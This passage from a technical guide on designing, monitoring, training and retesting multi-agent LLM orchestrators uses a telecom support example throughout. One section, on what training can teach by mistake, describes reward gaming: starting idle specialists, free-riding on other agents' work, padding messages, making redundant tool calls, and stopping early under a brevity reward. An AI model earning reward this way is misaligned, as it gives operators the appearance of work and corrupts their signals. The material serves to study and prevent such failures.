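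Ordinary software can prevent some delegation errors more reliably than a prompt can. In *AOrchestra*, the orchestrator writes every delegation message as four fields: an instruction, the relevant context, the permitted tools and the model to use. The specialist's answer typically has a summary of the result, any files or references, and error messages if something failed. A telecom version could use fields that software can check:

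| Field | Message to scheduling | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 20718 | Software copies it from the customer's record |
| Task | Move Wednesday's visit | It matches one open subtask |
| Conditions | Friday, after 1 p.m. | The field isn't empty |
| Facts from other specialists | Replace the outside cable | The field isn't empty if technical support reported a fault |
| Tools | Read and change appointments | They match scheduling's permissions |
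| Report | New time, job notes, any error | Scheduling fills in every part |

The first check would have prevented the mistyped account number 20781. But a form can lose information it has no field for, as happened with the contract reviewer's identity in EAIR. A free-text field reduces that risk, and the test set should include requests with unusual facts.

The evidence for a separate context field is thin. On 50 GAIA questions, *AOrchestra* reports 86% accuracy when specialists received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited all the context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected the context. But the paper's scores by difficulty level work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. A lead of four questions out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

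A filter outside the model enforces the rule that each specialist receives only the information it needs. The developer lists the fields each specialist may receive, and software masks the rest before sending the message. Access to tools should be limited in the same way. If only billing has the refund function, a refund request misrouted to technical support fails visibly instead of going through.

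Fixed routes suit requests that software can recognise from structured data. If a customer presses "change my appointment" in the company's app, a program can call scheduling without using a model. Rules that search free text for words are riskier, as the IBM router's mistakes on data queries showed. The orchestrator should still be able to add calls, since a customer who pressed that button may then mention a double charge.

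To prevent premature termination, software can keep a list of open subtasks and reject any attempt to finish while one remains. Each subtask leaves the list in one of three ways:

- It is done, and the software has evidence such as a refund reference or a changed appointment.
- It is unnecessary, because a stated condition failed. For example, the visit doesn't have to move if the remote fix worked.
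- It is impossible for now, and the reply says so.

Without the last option, an orchestrator that can't reach scheduling would keep trying until it hit a limit.

Repairs like these can cause new failures. Masking fields in AgentLeak also lowered the share of completed tasks, LADDER's check on each subgoal left less time for later subgoals, and more specialised agents in MS-Eval replaced under-delegation with over-delegation.

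### Monitoring a run while it happens

SupervisorAgent, published in October 2025, adds a model that can intervene during a run. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *STOP WASTING YOUR TOKENS*, put a filter of ordinary code in front of it, so the extra model runs only when a step meets one of these conditions:

| Trigger | Condition on GAIA | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished specialist | Its report arrives | Replace the report with a condensed one |
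| Error | A tool or a piece of code fails | Correct the output, add advice, or have another agent verify it |
| Possible inefficiency | Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve the behaviour or add advice |
| Long output | More than 3,000 characters | Replace it with a shorter version |

The supervisor sees the overall task, the agent's subtask and its recent steps, plus the whole trace if it suspects inefficiency. It adds advice to the end of the tool's output and keeps the original text, whereas a replacement removes that text. The supervisor can give advice at most twice per subtask, which stops it from endlessly advising an agent that doesn't respond. This limit doesn't apply to corrections or shortened outputs.

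When every agent used GPT-4.1, the supervisor cut average token use on GAIA from 528,000 to 371,000 per question, a 29.7% reduction even after counting its own tokens. Accuracy stayed at 50.9%, because the system answered two fewer medium questions correctly but two more hard ones. Runs took 321 seconds with the supervisor, up from 234 without it. Token use fell by 16.6% in the comparison that allowed two attempts and by 26.5% in the one that allowed three.

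Shortening text accounted for a little under half of the saving. Without that function, the saving dropped to 16.0% and the extra delay almost disappeared. The published figures by level imply a saving of about 31% without the advice on inefficiency, slightly more than with it. These results give little reason to install SupervisorAgent to fix repeated calls. Lin and colleagues argue that advice and error correction protect accuracy, which fell to 48.5% without advice and 47.9% without error correction, but those drops are only four and five questions out of 165.

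They also report a 50% token saving on the 30 questions that used the most tokens. If they chose those questions by token use in the unsupervised runs, part of the saving would appear in any second run, even an unsupervised one, because some of the original runs used unusually many tokens by chance.

Their main example needs similar caution because the supervised and unsupervised runs used different brands' sites. The task was to find which meat a dog-harness brand mentioned in a story on its website. The unsupervised system paged through one brand's site, searched elsewhere and gave up. The supervised system was on the site of the brand with the story. Its supervisor told an agent to stop paging and use the search tool, and the system found the answer, bacon. None of the published interventions explains how the system reached that site.

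The researchers describe three weaknesses of the supervisor. It can drop or invent details when it shortens very long outputs, some of which exceeded 200,000 characters. Its advice can be poor or fail to break a loop. Its usefulness also depends on the underlying model. Qwen3-235B produced so many malformed tool calls that correcting them used up part of the savings, while a stronger model may make subtle mistakes that don't set off any trigger. The researchers also found that agents use details that look like noise, such as a page's HTML structure or a notice that the text was cut off.

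For the telecom company, the worst case is a shortened report from technical support that no longer mentions the cable. A tester should check each report, before and after shortening, against the list of facts that other specialists need. Preventing duplicate refunds still requires an idempotency key, because the loop trigger doesn't count a reworded request as identical, and the second call already pays out.

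### Training the orchestrator

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good decisions. In reinforcement learning, it tries different decisions and receives a numerical reward based on the result.

*AOrchestra* trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, as an orchestrator by supervised fine-tuning on about 2,000 example runs by Gemini-3-Flash. With Gemini-3-Flash specialists, its accuracy on GAIA rose from 56.97% to 68.48%, or 19 more correct answers out of 165. The cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, partly because the trained model made 56% more attempts. Each additional correct answer cost about $2.80. A Gemini-3-Flash orchestrator without fine-tuning reached 80.0% at $0.79 per question, so replacing the model was the better repair here. The paper doesn't report how many of the extra attempts repeated finished work.

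Rewriting the orchestrator's prompt was cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read batches of six runs and edited the instructions over five rounds. With a mixture of specialist models, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain is only five questions, but the lower cost makes prompt rewriting worth trying before any training.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TCAndon-Router*, trained a 4-billion-parameter router for Tencent's cloud support. It writes a short explanation and then selects one or more specialists. If A is the set it selects and A* is the correct set, the reward is

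$$R = \alpha\,\frac{|A \cap A^*|}{|A|} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|A \cap A^*|}{|A^*|} - \beta\,\max(|A|-|A^*|,\,0)$$

The first fraction is precision and the second is coverage, or recall. The last term penalizes choosing too many specialists. Suppose the telecom customer needs both billing and technical support, and a developer sets α to 0.5 and β to 0.1. Choosing both specialists scores 1.00, choosing billing alone scores 0.75, and adding scheduling to the correct pair scores 0.73.

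Under this formula, omitting a needed specialist scores slightly higher than adding an unneeded one. But the paper's text describes coverage as all-or-nothing, which would cut the reward for billing alone to 0.50 and reverse the ranking. Such cases are worth working through before copying the reward, because the definition of coverage determines which error training favors.

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the rise in F1 on Tencent's own support questions, from 80.8% for the original model to 93.8%. Reinforcement learning added 0.2 points there, but it helped much more on a set of multi-turn conversations, where accuracy rose from 86.3% to 91.6%. According to Zhao and colleagues, it corrected a tendency to choose only one specialist. The final router chose 1.37 specialists per question on average. Its remaining errors came from vague questions, specialised terms, and selections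 that contradicted its own explanation. A tester can look for these contradictions by comparing the explanation with the list of specialists.

A router can also learn from the specialists' results. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to choose among 11 search agents. The reward depended partly on the quality of the chosen agent's results and included a penalty for choosing no specialised agent when the query needed one. For a query about a protein's structure, two prompted models chose the genomics agent because of the word "protein", while the trained router chose the academic agent. The trained router took 120 milliseconds per choice, compared with 684 for Amazon Nova Lite and 2,457 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

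The router's advantage in search quality is harder to interpret. It averaged 0.77 on NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for Nova Lite and 0.55 for Haiku. But Kondapalli and colleagues compare each list only with the best ordering of the same results, so ten equally mediocre results score a perfect 1, and a list scores 0 only if nothing in it is relevant. They also don't report the router's score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the reward added.

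### Rewarding fewer calls without teaching early stopping

Repeated calls invite an obvious reward: pay the orchestrator for making fewer calls. Yang and colleagues trained a router that can call up to four specialists and must call at least one before it answers. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let n be the number of calls. For output in a valid format, the reward is

$$r = 0.9\,C + 0.1\,C\,\frac{4-n}{3}$$

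Because C multiplies both terms, a wrong answer gets zero reward, no matter how few calls the router made. The table compares this reward with two others that lack that protection.

| Calls | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer, if the bonus ignored C | Any answer, if only brevity counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
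| 4 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the router answers correctly 70% of the time after one call and 80% after two. The reward that Yang and colleagues use averages 0.70 for one call and 0.77 for two, so the router learns to make the second call. If the reward counted only brevity, it would be 1.00 for one call and 0.67 for two, and the router would learn to stop after one call even if all its answers were wrong.

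A bonus that ignores correctness is harmful on hard requests. Suppose a second call raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 13%. Under the actual reward, making the call scores 0.126 and stopping scores 0.100. With a bonus for every answer, stopping would score higher, at 0.190 compared with 0.184 for making the call.

Even the safer formula discourages calls that help only a little. If the second call raised accuracy from 70% to 72%, the average reward would fall from 0.700 to 0.696. A company that wants that two-point gain has to give the bonus less weight.

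Training a 7-billion-parameter router this way raised accuracy from 79.6% to 87.3% on links and from 68.4% to 72.4% on categories. The paper doesn't report how many calls the trained router made, so it's unclear whether the bonus reduced them. Because the specialists stayed the same, Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to better coordination. But the router also writes the final answer, so it may have learned the subject matter as well. Category accuracy rose by 9.5 points on an unseen network of arXiv papers that resembles one in the training data, but by only 0.5 and 1.4 points on the other two unseen networks.

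### What training can teach by mistake

Zhang's May 2026 survey collects ways a model can earn a reward without doing the intended work. The telecom examples are invented.

| What earns the reward | What the system may learn | Telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | To start specialists that do nothing useful | Three line tests run at once |
| The team's shared result | To let one specialist contribute almost nothing | Scheduling earns credit for billing's refund |
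| A judge's rating of messages | To write longer messages | Technical support receives the whole complaint |
| Successful tool calls | To make redundant calls | Billing reads the ledger five times |
| Approval by a closely related model | To make mistakes that the judge shares | Both accept a promised visit as a booked one |

An orchestrator can also start training with no habit of delegating, so it produces no successful delegations to learn from. According to Zhang, Moonshot used two temporary bonuses to get past this stage when training Kimi K2.5. One rewarded parallel work, and the other rewarded runs in which the specialists finished, so that the orchestrator couldn't gain reward merely by starting them. The weight of both bonuses fell to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce this.

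A single reward at the end of a long run is also a weak signal about each decision in it. The telecom reward has to depend on the ledger as well as the final reply. If it depends only on the reply, a run with a duplicate refund gets the full reward, and training reinforces the second billing call along with the correct ones.

The survey of 84 works up to 4 May 2026 found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The more recent router trained by Yang and colleagues does learn when to answer instead of calling again, but it makes at most four calls, on questions with one known answer. It never has to decide whether a line reset has settled or a refund is still in progress, so a company that trains an orchestrator still has to test separately whether it stops at the right time.

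### Retesting after a repair

The same procedure works for a new prompt, a filter or a trained model:

1. Before running anything, write down the target failure, the most likely side effect and the smallest improvement worth having.
2. Set aside some requests that nobody reads while working on the repair. Keep near-copies of a request on the same side of the split.
3. Fix the versions of the models, tools and simulated records, and change only the repair.
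4. Run every request several times with the old version and several times with the new one, restoring the records before each run. Alternate the versions, so that a change at the model's vendor affects both.
5. Score the traces without knowing which version produced them.
6. Compare each request with itself, and report every failure rate together with cost and running time.

Suppose the telecom company adds a rule that blocks any call resembling an earlier one. The tester runs 200 requests five times with each version, and says that a request has a failure if the failure occurs in at least three of the five runs. These are invented results:

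| Measure | Before | After | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | 30 | 12 | 22 | 4 |
| Missing call | 8 | 19 | 3 | 14 |
| Misrouting | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross-agent leakage | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Missing context | 14 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Premature termination | 7 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Handled correctly | 141 | 143 | 17 | 19 |
| Average cost per run | £0.21 | £0.18 | | |

The number of requests handled correctly barely changed, so a test that reported only success and cost would have approved the repair. The last two columns contain the evidence about each failure, because requests with the same result in both versions don't favour either one. If the rule had no effect, a request that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. With b requests failing only before and c only after, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

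$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is McNemar's exact test. For repeated calls, the split of 22 to 4 gives p = 0.0005. For missing calls, the split of 3 to 14 gives

$$p = \frac{2\,(1+17+136+680)}{2^{17}} = 0.013$$

The sample therefore supports both changes. The share of requests with a missing call rose by 5.5 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.5). The evidence on premature termination is much weaker, since a split of 4 to 9 gives p = 0.27.

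With six failure types in the table, the p-value for one of them could easily fall below 0.05 by chance, so the tester names the likely side effect in advance. Here the tester named only repeated and missing calls, so a cautious threshold is 0.025 for each, and both p-values fall below it. If the tester had noticed the missing calls only afterwards, the threshold for six comparisons would be about 0.008, and the result would need confirmation on new requests.

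A smaller test could have missed the problem. In a pilot with 50 requests, a split of 1 to 4 for missing calls would give p = 0.38. Counting all 1,000 runs per version as independent would overstate the evidence, because five runs of one request tend to fail for the same reason. Some failures also need a stricter threshold than three runs in five. A duplicate refund in even one run costs the company £42, so the tester should also report the number of affected runs.

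Whether to keep the rule depends on which calls it blocked. Most of the repeated calls might have been extra line tests, which cost pennies, but if a call to scheduling is missing, an engineer goes to an empty house. The tester should read the traces of the 14 requests that lost a call. If the rule often blocked a second line test after a reset, the developer could allow a repeat whenever the line's status has changed.

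That revision is a new repair designed around these 200 requests, so the developer should test it on the requests set aside at the start. Those should include some that differ in kind from those used for the repair, such as complaints about a new service, because the router trained by Yang and colleagues improved most on the unseen categories of data that most resembled its training data.
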